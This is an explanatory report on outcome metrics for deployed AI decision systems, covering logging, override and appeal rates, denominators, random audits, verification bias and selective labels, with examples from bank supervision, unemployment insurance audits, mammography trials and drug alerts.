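# Outcome metrics for deployed AI decision systems: overrides, harm, escalation and appeals

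## What is recorded after an AI system decides

Outcome metrics measure what an AI system's decisions led to after an organization put the system into use. Some count how many decisions were right, how many a person changed, and how many people appealed. Others track the harm that followed, or whether the system stayed within its authority. They all describe a decision system, which is an AI model together with the tools, rules, permissions and people through which it decides or recommends something about a case. Examples include a bank's loan scoring system and an AI system that settles insurance claims.

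Developers also test AI systems before release, mostly in controlled settings. According to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), those tests are not enough because real use brings situations that no test covered and a model can produce different outputs from the same input. So an organization has to keep measuring while the system is running, and what it can measure depends on what it recorded at the time.

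### The life of a case

A homeowner sends an insurer a claim for repairing a wet ceiling, with photographs and a plumber's invoice. These documents are the input to the insurer's agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as paying a claim or changing a file. The agent's output is a recommendation to deny the claim, because the policy excludes slow leaks and the stain looks like the result of one. The amount is above a limit the insurer has set, so a rule escalates the claim, which means passing it to a person instead of letting the agent decide. The reviewer can accept the recommendation or override it, which means replacing it with a different decision before it takes effect. In this case the reviewer accepts it, and the insurer executes the decision by sending a denial letter.

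The homeowner appeals and encloses a statement from the plumber that a pipe had burst. A second employee reverses the denial and the insurer pays. This reversal is a correction, which means changing or undoing a decision after it has taken effect. The real-world outcome includes whether the pipe had in fact burst, which settles who was right, and the two months the homeowner spent under a damp ceiling. The insurer may also find and correct a mistake without an appeal, and most claims go through without review or appeal.

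If the insurer's database keeps only the current status of each claim, this claim is now listed as "paid" and looks like a success. The database no longer shows the wrong recommendation or the missed error, which is a wrong output that a human reviewer accepted. To keep a record of both, the insurer has to add a new entry at each step without changing the earlier ones.

| Step | What to record | What the organization cannot work out without it |
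|---|---|---|
| Input | Case number, time of arrival, the documents and data the system had | Whether a wrong output came from wrong information |
| Output | Version of the system, the full recommendation with any reason or score, time | Which version made which mistakes |
| Review or escalation | The rule that sent the case to a person, the reviewer's action and reason, time opened and closed | Override rates and missed errors |
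| Execution | The action, the amount, the permission behind it, time | Whether the action was within the system's authority |
| Correction | Old and new decision, who made the change and why, date | How often decisions came undone |
| Real-world outcome | What happened, how the organization learned of it, date | Whether the decision was right and whether it did harm |
| Appeal | Date, grounds, final result | How often appeals succeed |

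The recorded version has to cover everything that shapes the output: the model, its instructions, the escalation rules and the tools. This matters because the system may have changed by the time outcomes are known. Banks had the same problem with credit scores. A borrower's creditworthiness can take 18 to 24 months to show, according to *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. By then the lender may have changed its scoring model, its marketing or both. The OCC therefore recommended a "portfolio chronology log" of events that could have affected the results, and noted that many banks did not keep one.

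If an agent can answer the same request differently on two occasions, the organization has to log the output itself. Storing only the input and the agent's version would take less space, but rerunning the case later would not reliably reproduce what the reviewer saw.

Of a reviewer's actions, organizations are most likely to leave plain acceptance unrecorded, since nothing changed. But without that record, nobody can count the cases that reviewers saw or find the errors they let through. Recording how long each review took also helps, because an acceptance after four seconds is different evidence from one after ten minutes. The OCC bulletin sorted lenders' reasons for overriding a score into three kinds: bank policy, information that the model lacked, and "gut feeling". A lender can add a policy to the system as a rule and missing information as an input, but it needs to check gut feelings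 against what later happened.

These entries are rarely stored in one place. The agent's output may be in a vendor's system, the payment in a ledger and the appeal in a folder of letters, linked only by a shared case number. Participants in NIST's workshops named fragmented logging as an obstacle, and Rao and colleagues add that activity logs may contain personal data that an organization cannot legally share without consent. A complete log also contains detailed information about every claimant, so someone has to decide who may read it and how long to keep it.

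### One insurer, several denominators

This example of an invented insurer uses the same figures for every measure. The insurer's AI agent handles 100,000 claims a month. It escalates 10,000 to a person, each with a recommendation, and decides the other 90,000 alone, paying 80,000 and denying 10,000. If its own decisions also count as recommendations, the agent makes 5,000 wrong recommendations a month, 2,000 on escalated claims and 3,000 on claims it decides alone.

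| | Escalated | Decided alone | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Recommendation wrong | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Share wrong | 20% | 3.3% | 5% |

Only the first row of the table comes straight from a log. A real insurer would not know the 5,000 or the 2,000, because nothing marks a claim as wrongly paid when the agent pays it. It would first have to settle what counts as the right answer, then estimate both figures, for instance by having experts decide a random sample of claims again. Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth, meaning a trusted set of right answers, among the barriers to monitoring, and cite earlier work by Dolin and others that describes such answers as late, costly or unavailable. The invented figures let readers check each measure against errors that a real insurer could not see.

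A manager at this insurer could report an error rate of 20%, 3.3% or 5%, and all three would be correct, because they differ only in the denominator. The choice of denominator matters even more for override rates. Dividing the number of recommendations that reviewers replaced by the 10,000 claims they saw gives a rate ten times as high as dividing it by all 100,000 claims. The higher rate measures how often reviewers replace the recommendations they see, while the lower one measures the share of all claims they changed. An insurer that switched from the higher rate to the lower one between two quarterly reports could announce a tenfold improvement even though its agent had not changed.

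The denominator of an appeal rate must also cover the right period. Appeals that arrive in June mostly concern claims denied in earlier months, so if the insurer divides June's appeals by June's denials while business is growing, the rate will be too low. A safer method is to follow the claims denied in one month for a fixed time and count how many are appealed.

The OCC had to deal with denominators in 1997. Vendors of scoring models mostly agreed on the two kinds of override. In a high-side override the lender declines an applicant who scored above the cutoff, and in a low-side override it approves one who scored below. But the definitions that lenders used to evaluate the rates varied, so the OCC fixed them:

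- High-side override rate = declined applicants with scores above the cutoff ÷ all applicants with scores above the cutoff
- Low-side override rate = approved applicants with scores below the cutoff ÷ all applicants with scores below the cutoff

If 1,000 people apply for a loan, 300 score below the cutoff and the bank approves 30 of those 300, the low-side override rate is 30 out of 300, or 10%. Dividing by all 1,000 applicants would give 3%, which would make it look as if the bank nearly always follows its model.

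Some banks shrank the figure in another way. They used a band of scores, such as 190 to 210, instead of a single cutoff, sent everyone in the band to an analyst, and left those applicants out of the override analysis. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended measuring from the top of the band, 210, partly because a lender learns most about its model from marginal applicants. The invented insurer's 10,000 escalated claims correspond to that band, and leaving them out would remove two-fifths of the agent's errors from the figures.

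### Origins in bank supervision

Bank supervisors were asking for most of these records long before anyone deployed an AI agent, though they did not always interpret them the same way. In 1997 the OCC was concerned mainly about the people overriding the model. It said that too many overrides defeated the purpose of a scoring model, and that a bank with a good model should use overrides "with considerable caution". It also acknowledged that heavy overriding might point to a factor missing from the model, and that rates could rise for a while after a bank introduced a new system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, took a similar view in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its credit card examination manual whose text dates from March 2007. The chapter warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cutoff,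 and tells examiners to review the number and types of overrides and their effect on the quality of the bank's loans.

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC shifted the emphasis to the model in joint guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve attached to its supervisory letter SR 11-7. The agencies treated an override as an indication that the model was in some respect not performing as intended (OCC, 2011). They asked banks to examine the reasons for overrides and to track how the overridden cases turned out. A model would often need revision if the override rate was high or if overrides consistently improved on the model's results. The second finding is more informative, because a high rate alone could result from either a bad model or stubborn reviewers.

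The same guidance asked banks for "outcomes analysis", a comparison of a model's outputs with what happened. One form is back-testing, in which a bank checks the model's forecasts against results from a period that it did not use to build the model. Where those results take years to arrive, the agencies wanted banks to use early-warning measures in the meantime, but not as a replacement for back-testing. They also wanted all changes to a model's code logged so that auditors could trace them.

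The FDIC manual describes a gap in outcomes analysis. A lender sees repayment only for the loans it made. It has to infer how rejected applicants would have behaved, because lending to them just to find out would cost too much. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, and more logging can't fix it because the missing outcome never occurred.

Override records can also be biased. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, its 2017 adoption of the 2011 guidance, warns that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. The warning was written with bank managers in mind. If it carries over to insurance, a claims department under pressure to cut payouts will question mistakes that favor claimants more readily than mistakes that hurt them, and the override log will make the agent look more generous than it is.

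On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring but has no passage on overrides. It excludes generative AI (models that produce content such as text and images) and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave those systems to banks' own risk management. The guidance sets no enforceable standard, even for the models it covers, and the agencies say they will not criticize a bank for departing from it. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

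The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also rescinded the 1997 bulletin and its appendix, including the OCC's definitions of the two override rates. The agencies gave no reason in either document for dropping overrides. The timing is awkward, since a bank that ran an agent like the invented insurer's would have people reviewing thousands of recommendations a month, and this guidance doesn't explain how to count what those people did.

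Other supervisors' documents may fill part of the gap. The OCC (2026) has also given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in work such as credit decisions and payments. The framework covers human control, performance monitoring and auditability. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group of state bank supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI. None of these bank documents governs insurers, but an insurer can still use the 1997 denominators and the 2011 advice to track how overrides turned out, both of which remain sensible.

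### What NIST found about current practice

NIST's report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, surveys what practitioners find difficult. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops into themes, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The workshop quotations come from notes and chat logs, so they are at best close to verbatim. The report is good evidence of what people in the field worry about, but weaker evidence of how often organizations fail to monitor their AI systems, because nobody counted those failures.

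Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does its infrastructure provide consistent service?
- Human factors: how do people and the system interact, and are its outputs clear and of high quality?
- Security: is it open to attack or misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and directives?
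- Large-scale impacts: what are its wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing?

The number six deserves little weight, because while drafting the categories the team gave paper abstracts to three language models with a prompt suggesting about six. Staff then revised the result and workshop participants vetted it. The team acknowledges that the categories overlap, and outcome metrics fall under several of them. Whether a claim was rightly paid is a question of functionality, while an agent's payment above its limit could fall under security or compliance. Appeals don't clearly fit any category and come up only in a remark about how developers enforce their terms of service.

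Some problems turned up in every category. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and often did not know what to measure or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. Measures made for one use may not suit another, which makes shared tools hard to build. Participants repeatedly complained about cost, particularly where a person has to check the results. Several saw little incentive to report incidents. On functionality, people seemed to know roughly what they wanted to measure but not how. They lacked correct answers to compare results with, and had trouble setting baselines, detecting gradual decline and following results over long periods.

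Rao and colleagues' report found the widest range of problems in human factors, the category closest to overrides, escalation and trust. Human factors also made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that research has neglected it. They list five gaps. Researchers have done too little on the feedback loop between people and AI systems. Organizations poorly understand what users intend or perceive, how people change their behavior as they use a system, and who the users are. Organizations also make little use of the usage data they already collect. One participant asked how to document the way users change because of the system, which is a question about reliance, meaning what people do with the system's output. The report offers no method for answering it. Its human factors section also has no formula for an override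 or escalation rate, and no way to tell whether reviewers improve on the system's recommendations.

The section lists one barrier, which concerns asking users directly. A participant predicted that most people would ignore automated requests such as pop-up surveys and that only the unhappy would answer. The section adds, drawing on work by Dai and others, that people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or if they do not know that they can. A survey of the insurer's claimants could therefore overstate discontent among those who saw it and miss the people who never learned that they could object.

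## Task success and how the right answer is found

The invented insurer's agent closes 90,000 of its 100,000 monthly claims without a person. A manager could report this as a 90% success rate, although 3,000 of those decisions are wrong. "Success" can mean at least four things:

- Activity is the work the system did, such as reading documents or writing code.
- Completion means that a case reached an end state, such as a closed claim.
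- Verified success means that an independent check found the result right.
- Benefit is how much better off people are than they would have been without the system.

An organization can count activity and completion from its logs. To measure verified success, it needs the right answer for at least a sample of cases. To measure benefit, it also needs to know what would have happened without the system. At the insurer, the agent closes 90% of all claims alone, but only 87% alone and correctly.

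### From writing code to shipping it

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much extra activity turns into finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to see when some of them adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who now seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

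Interactive coding agents, which edit code alongside the developer, raised the number of lines changed by 741%, commits (saved bundles of changes) by 109% and pull requests (changes submitted for review) by 65%. They raised releases (packaged versions of a program) by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues also added up the effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work unsupervised, and found that commits rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

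The 180% rise in commits includes the work of unsupervised agents, but the 30% rise in releases does not. The study gives no release effect for these agents, partly because they cannot publish a release directly. Without them, commits still rose by about 140%, far more than releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the people who still have to review code and launch products, whose work did not speed up as much as code-writing.

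The study is observational, so some adopters may have been entering a busy period. To check for this bias, the researchers applied their method to Docker, a coding tool without AI, and found a lasting rise in commits of about 23%. Even if that whole rise were bias, most of the AI effect would remain.

Counting app releases still measures only whether work was completed. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the researchers could not tell which from their data. They could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and had no data on software that companies build for internal use.

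### When giving up counts as success

Businesses often use completion as a proxy for success because it takes no extra work to record. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, defines two kinds of completion on a page titled *Autonomous Resolution*: a "hard" resolution, where the customer confirms that the problem is solved, and a "soft" one, where the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom staff explained in a forum thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, that the company bills a conversation as resolved when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. A business that judges Fin by the same count is therefore using a number that also determines how much Intercom earns.

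- Resolution rate without a person = cases closed without a person ÷ all cases
- Repeat contact rate = closed cases in which the customer returned about the same problem within a fixed time ÷ all closed cases

The resolution rate includes customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer. Tracking repeat contacts identifies some of them. According to a user's post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), Intercom withdraws a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but not if they email or phone three days later. Another user's request, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), points out that even customers who confirm a solution may later discover that it didn't work. Intercom's forum now marks that request as released. A repeat contact rate that includes customers who return with a new question can make the agent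 look worse than it is.

At the insurer, repeat contact would miss most of the errors. Of the 3,000 wrong decisions the agent makes alone, 2,000 are payments and 1,000 are denials. People who receive money they were not owed have little reason to call, and some people who are wrongly denied will assume the insurer was right.

Figures can also leave out failures altogether. An inspector general's audit of the US Social Security Administration found that about 25 million calls in fiscal year 2025 ended without service because callers hung up, missed a callback or got a busy signal. According to Fox News' *OIG report shows major turnaround*, the agency's wait-time figures left out all of these calls, so the average wait could improve when more callers gave up.

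### Four sources of a right answer

To get from completion to verified success, an organization has to compare decisions with something outside the system. It has four main options.

| Source | Typical delay | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Later events | Months or years | The event is only a stand-in for what matters, or the decision itself changed it |
| Expert re-decision | Days or weeks | Experts disagree, take shortcuts or cannot reach the people involved |
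| Rule checks | Seconds | They cover only what a rule can state |
| AI graders | Seconds or minutes | They share the agent's mistakes, and their false alarms can outnumber real errors |

Later events can settle questions that experts would argue about, but they take time. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, used tissue analysis to confirm that a woman had breast cancer and 24 months of follow-up without cancer to confirm that she did not.

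The recorded event may also differ from what the organization cares about. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, describe a lender that wants to judge creditworthiness but records defaults, some of which result from natural disasters. They also point out that decisions change outcomes. If a social worker investigates a family and connects it with support, the abuse that a system predicted may never happen, and a sound prediction will look wrong.

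US unemployment insurance has long had experts re-decide claims. Every week, states draw random samples of paid and denied claims, and investigators examine them again, often asking the worker and employers new questions. The quality of these audits depends on how much work goes into them. The Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* describes a 1991 pilot in four states that compared telephone and in-person investigations. Telephone investigations cost about half as much, but in three of the states they found a rate of overpaid dollars only 60% as high. An insurer that switched to a cheaper audit could therefore report fewer errors even if its decisions had not improved.

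Investigators also cannot reach everyone. In the year to June 2023, they found errors in 14% of paid claims when the claimant answered their questionnaire and 25% when the claimant did not. People with something to hide may have been less likely to reply, or the failure to reply may have led investigators to record an error, since claimants must supply information to stay eligible. The Department of Labor says non-response does not significantly affect its national results because investigators have other sources. People whose claims a state has denied are even harder to reach. Depending on the kind of denial, 43% to 57% of those cases had no claimant interview.

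Experts also need a definition of "wrong". *Workers Denied*, an issue brief for the National Employment Law Project (O'Rourke, 2025), found that 97% of California's 2023 denials for insufficient earnings contained an error, but only 26% were improper, meaning the worker was entitled to benefits. In most cases with errors, the state had mishandled a check of the worker's more recent earnings, but the worker would not have qualified anyway. Before an audit starts, the insurer has to decide whether a correct denial for a bad reason counts as an error.

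Rule checks are much cheaper. Since 2008, states have had to match audited payments with the National Directory of New Hires, a federal register that can reveal people who drew benefits after starting a job. An insurer can similarly check every payment against the policy's dates and limits. But no such rule could have established whether the homeowner's ceiling was wet from a slow leak or a burst pipe.

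An AI grader is a model that judges the agent's output. It can read every case, but Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. A grader that sees only the homeowner's original photographs and invoice may make the same mistake as the agent, particularly if both use the same model.

Even a fairly good grader can badly misjudge the number of errors when errors are rare. Suppose one catches 90% of the agent's wrong decisions and mistakenly flags 5% of the right ones. Among the 90,000 decisions it would flag 2,700 of the 3,000 wrong ones and 4,350 of the 87,000 right ones. The apparent error rate would be 7.8%, more than twice the true rate. If the insurer knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the figure:

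- True error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)
- (7.8% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 3.3%

The estimated error rate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the insurer believed the false alarm rate was 4% instead of 5%, its estimate would be about 4.5%. Experts therefore still have to check a random sample of the grader's judgments, including cases it did not flag.

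### The Swedish mammography trial

A trial of breast screening in Sweden shows how long it can take to measure the outcome that matters. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, a system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and helped them look for cancer. In the other group, two radiologists read the mammograms.

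The detection rate was the first result available. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference could have been due to chance. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, a clear difference, and AI cut the reading workload by 44%.

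Detecting more cancers is good only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, so they could conclude that AI support was not unacceptably worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

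Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, but the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* make that gain harder to interpret. Screening caught 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet the AI group had 65 more recorded cases. Some of that difference may be chance, and some of the extra tumors would probably have turned up at a later screening. Others might never have caused symptoms. Sensitivity counts every cancer caught at screening as a success, which helps explain why it improved so much while interval cancers fell by only 11.

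Sánchez notes that the trial's analyses did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would have done no harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Even the interval cancer results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. A hospital that waited that long to judge its own AI system might have replaced it by then, so the hospital would still need faster measures, such as the detection rate, and some evidence that they predict the slower outcome.

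### Outcomes that never happen

Waiting doesn't help when a decision prevents the outcome from occurring. This is the selective labels problem that the FDIC described for rejected loan applicants. An example with figures shows how much it can hide:

1. A lender's model considers 1,000 applicants, approves 700 and rejects 300.
2. Two years later, 35 of the 700 borrowers have defaulted. The model was right about the other 665.
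3. A rejection was right if the applicant would have defaulted, but none of the 300 had a loan to repay.
4. If all 300 would have repaid, the model was right about 665 of the 1,000 applicants. If all 300 would have defaulted, it was right about 965.

The lender knows that its default rate is 5%, but the model's accuracy could be anywhere between 66.5% and 96.5%.

Some lenders will have a few loans that an officer approved against the model's advice. These loans are a poor guide to the other applicants the model rejected, because the officer may have approved them for a reason missing from the data, such as the applicant's new job. Guerdan and colleagues identify such information, which people have but the model lacks, as one way real decisions differ from laboratory tasks.

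A lender can learn more about the applicants it rejects by approving some of them at random, though it will lose money on those who default. If it lends to 60 of 300 rejected applicants and 12 default, it can estimate that 20% of the whole group would have defaulted, give or take about 10 percentage points.

### Cases that nobody checks

Verification bias arises when a right answer exists but people look for it mainly in cases that already seem suspicious. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* shows how large the effect can be. The study included 949 screen-detected cancers and 305 interval cancers. An AI system gave its highest score to 92.7% of the screen-detected cancers but only 40.0% of the interval cancers. The share across both groups was 79.9%, so counting only the cancers that screening found would have overstated it by 12.8 percentage points.

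At the insurer, people review only the 10,000 escalated claims, where 20% of the agent's recommendations are wrong. Applying that rate to all claims would give an estimate of 20,000 errors a month, four times the true number. Counting only the errors on escalated claims would give 2,000 and miss the other 3,000. Appeals are also selective, since hardly anyone appeals against a payment.

A random audit, in which experts decide a random sample of cases again, corrects verification bias because even unsuspicious cases have a known probability of selection. It cannot correct selective labels in lending, because an expert who studies a rejected application still won't know whether the applicant would have repaid. Audits work better for an insurer because its decision on a claim doesn't change whether the pipe burst, and an investigator can often find out.

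Random assignment can correct for selective labels, as in the example of the 60 loans. It can also measure benefit if an organization sends some cases through the AI system and others through its old process, then compares what happens to the people involved. The Swedish researchers could do this because both screening methods were acceptable. An insurer could randomly assign claims to the agent or to its staff, but it could not fairly deny valid claims at random. Neither random assignment nor a random audit corrects a poor proxy, and an audit is only as good as the experts who carry it out.

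### Auditing the insurer's 90,000 decisions

The insurer worries most about wrong denials, so when it audits the claims its agent decides alone, it checks a much larger share of denials than of payments. Experts draw separate random samples of 500 denials and 400 payments and decide each claim again without seeing the agent's decision.

| | Denials | Payments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's decisions | 10,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 |
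| Decisions checked | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Found wrong | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Error rate in the sample | 10% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Estimated errors among all decisions | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The raw rate of 6.7% is misleading because denials make up more than half of the sample but only a ninth of the agent's decisions. To correct this, the insurer weights each group's error rate by the group's share of all decisions:

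- p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂
- p = (1/9 × 10%) + (8/9 × 2.5%) = 3.3%

Here W₁ and W₂ are the shares of denials and payments among the 90,000 decisions, and p₁ and p₂ are the error rates that the experts found. Multiplying 3.3% by 90,000 gives 3,000 errors. This matches the true figure exactly only because the example is invented. Another random sample would give a somewhat different answer, and the standard error measures how much such answers typically vary:

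- SE = √[W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]
- SE = √[(1/9)² × 0.10 × 0.90/500 + (8/9)² × 0.025 × 0.975/400] = 0.0071

The symbols n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of checked denials and payments. The standard error is 0.71 percentage points, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 3.3% plus or minus 1.4 points, or roughly 1,750 to 4,250 errors a month. That interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the experts were right every time and finished every case. The audit is also too small to measure rare harms.

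About 96% of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the payments, because the insurer checked only 400 out of 80,000. With the same 900 checks, it could lower the standard error to about 0.57 points by checking roughly 174 denials and 726 payments. Its estimate for denials would then be less precise, so the better split depends on whether it cares more about the overall rate or about people it wrongly turned away.

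The unemployment insurance audits need weights for the same reason. Each state checks at least 150 denials of each type a year, whatever its size. In the year to June 2023, Alaska completed 149 audits of denials for insufficient earnings and California 134, although Alaska had issued about 2,500 such denials and California more than 157,000. Without weights, California's high rate of improper denials would hardly affect the national figure.

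Nationally, the Department of Labor estimated that 11% to 13% of denials were improper, depending on the type of denial, with margins of error below one percentage point. Improper payments, which include underpayments, were 14.9% of the money paid. These figures don't show which kind of mistake is more common, because one is a share of decisions and the other a share of dollars. The program puts no dollar value on improper denials, but O'Rourke cites a 1998 pilot that estimated they might cost workers more than 3% of all regular state benefits paid.

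## Override and correction rates

The insurer's audit covered the 90,000 claims that its agent decides alone. On the other 10,000, a person sees the agent's recommendation before it takes effect, and the log records whether that person accepted it. This makes an override rate easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because an override may correct a mistake or introduce one.

### Overrides, edits, interruptions and corrections

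People can change what a system does before, during or after its action, and each kind of change needs its own denominator.

| Action | What happens | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A person replaces an output with a different decision before it takes effect | Outputs replaced ÷ outputs reviewed |
| Edit | A person changes part of an output and uses the rest | Outputs changed ÷ outputs used, or the share of the text changed |
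| Interruption | A person stops an agent while it is working | Turns interrupted ÷ all turns |
| Correction | Someone changes or undoes a decision after it has taken effect | Decisions changed within a fixed time ÷ decisions that took effect |
| Rollback | A correction restores the earlier state | Actions undone within a fixed time ÷ actions that someone could undo |

A turn is the work an agent does from when it starts on an instruction until it next stops. An insurer makes a rollback when it recovers money it paid to the wrong person, but raising a payment that was too low is a correction and not a rollback.

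Edit rates are a poor guide to errors because people also edit text that is correct. In hospitals where AI systems listen to visits and draft the doctor's notes, clinicians corrected names and doses, but they also turned paragraphs into lists and moved a patient's history under another heading (*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers live pilots in which clinicians edited nearly every AI-drafted reply to a patient. If an insurer's reviewers reworded every denial letter, its edit rate would be 100% even if its agent never made a wrong decision.

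It is better to count errors separately from edits, because text that nobody edited may still be wrong. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with AI. The vendor supplied the percentage of text the physicians edited, and the physicians also checked 356 notes for four kinds of error, including omissions and invented content. *For the record*, a review of such systems, explains that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

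### The four results of a review

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can accept or override it. That makes four possible results, whether the reviewer is a claims handler, a judge with a risk score or a child protection worker. This is how the insurer's 10,000 escalated claims divide:

| | Reviewer accepted | Reviewer overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 7,700 | 300 | 8,000 |
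| Recommendation wrong | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

Several rates follow from the table:

- Override rate = all overrides ÷ recommendations reviewed = 1,500 ÷ 10,000 = 15%
- Appropriate share of overrides = appropriate overrides ÷ all overrides = 1,200 ÷ 1,500 = 80%
- Detection rate = wrong recommendations overridden ÷ all wrong recommendations = 1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 60%
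- Missed error rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations = 800 ÷ 2,000 = 40%
- False override rate = right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations = 300 ÷ 8,000 = 3.75%

The 80% figure holds only if reviewers also chose the right replacement each time. An override that replaces a wrong denial with a payment of the wrong amount is not appropriate.

The log contains only the bottom row of the table. Checking only the overrides would show that 80% were appropriate, but it would not show the 800 missed errors, which are all among the claims that reviewers accepted and make up about 9.4% of them.

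Very different reviewers could produce the same override rate of 15%:

| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Appropriate share of overrides | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never override a right recommendation | 1,500 | 0 | 100% | 500 |
| The insurer's reviewers | 1,200 | 300 | 80% | 800 |
| Pick claims to override at random | 300 | 1,200 | 20% | 1,700 |
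| Override only right recommendations | 0 | 1,500 | 0% | 2,000 |

The override rate depends on three quantities. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false override rate, then:

- Override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f
- 20% × 60% + 80% × 3.75% = 15%

A change in any of the three can change the override rate. Suppose the insurer improves its agent so that only 10% of the recommendations on escalated claims are wrong, while its reviewers work as before. The override rate falls to about 9.4%, and the appropriate share of overrides falls from 80% to 64%. A manager might conclude that the reviewers had become less attentive and less accurate, although only the agent had changed. Sending reviewers a different mix of claims could have the same effect.

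### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospitals have studied overrides for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function, and may show an alert. The doctor overrides the alert by prescribing the drug anyway. Much of this software follows fixed rules and doesn't use AI, but researchers face the same difficulty in judging what an override means as with AI systems.

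Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with rates in single studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that experts judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the studies examined patient outcomes.

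Two kinds of alert can have similar override rates even if the overrides are usually appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, including one by Nanji and colleagues of 157,483 alerts in US outpatient care between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers in that study overrode 52.6% of all alerts, including 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of kidney alerts. Experts found 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates might have considered both kinds of alert equally useless and switched off kidney alerts that prescribers were usually wrong to override.

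Ranking clinicians by override rate can be misleading. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 primary care providers who overrode drug interaction alerts most often. Experts reviewed eight overrides from each provider and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate.

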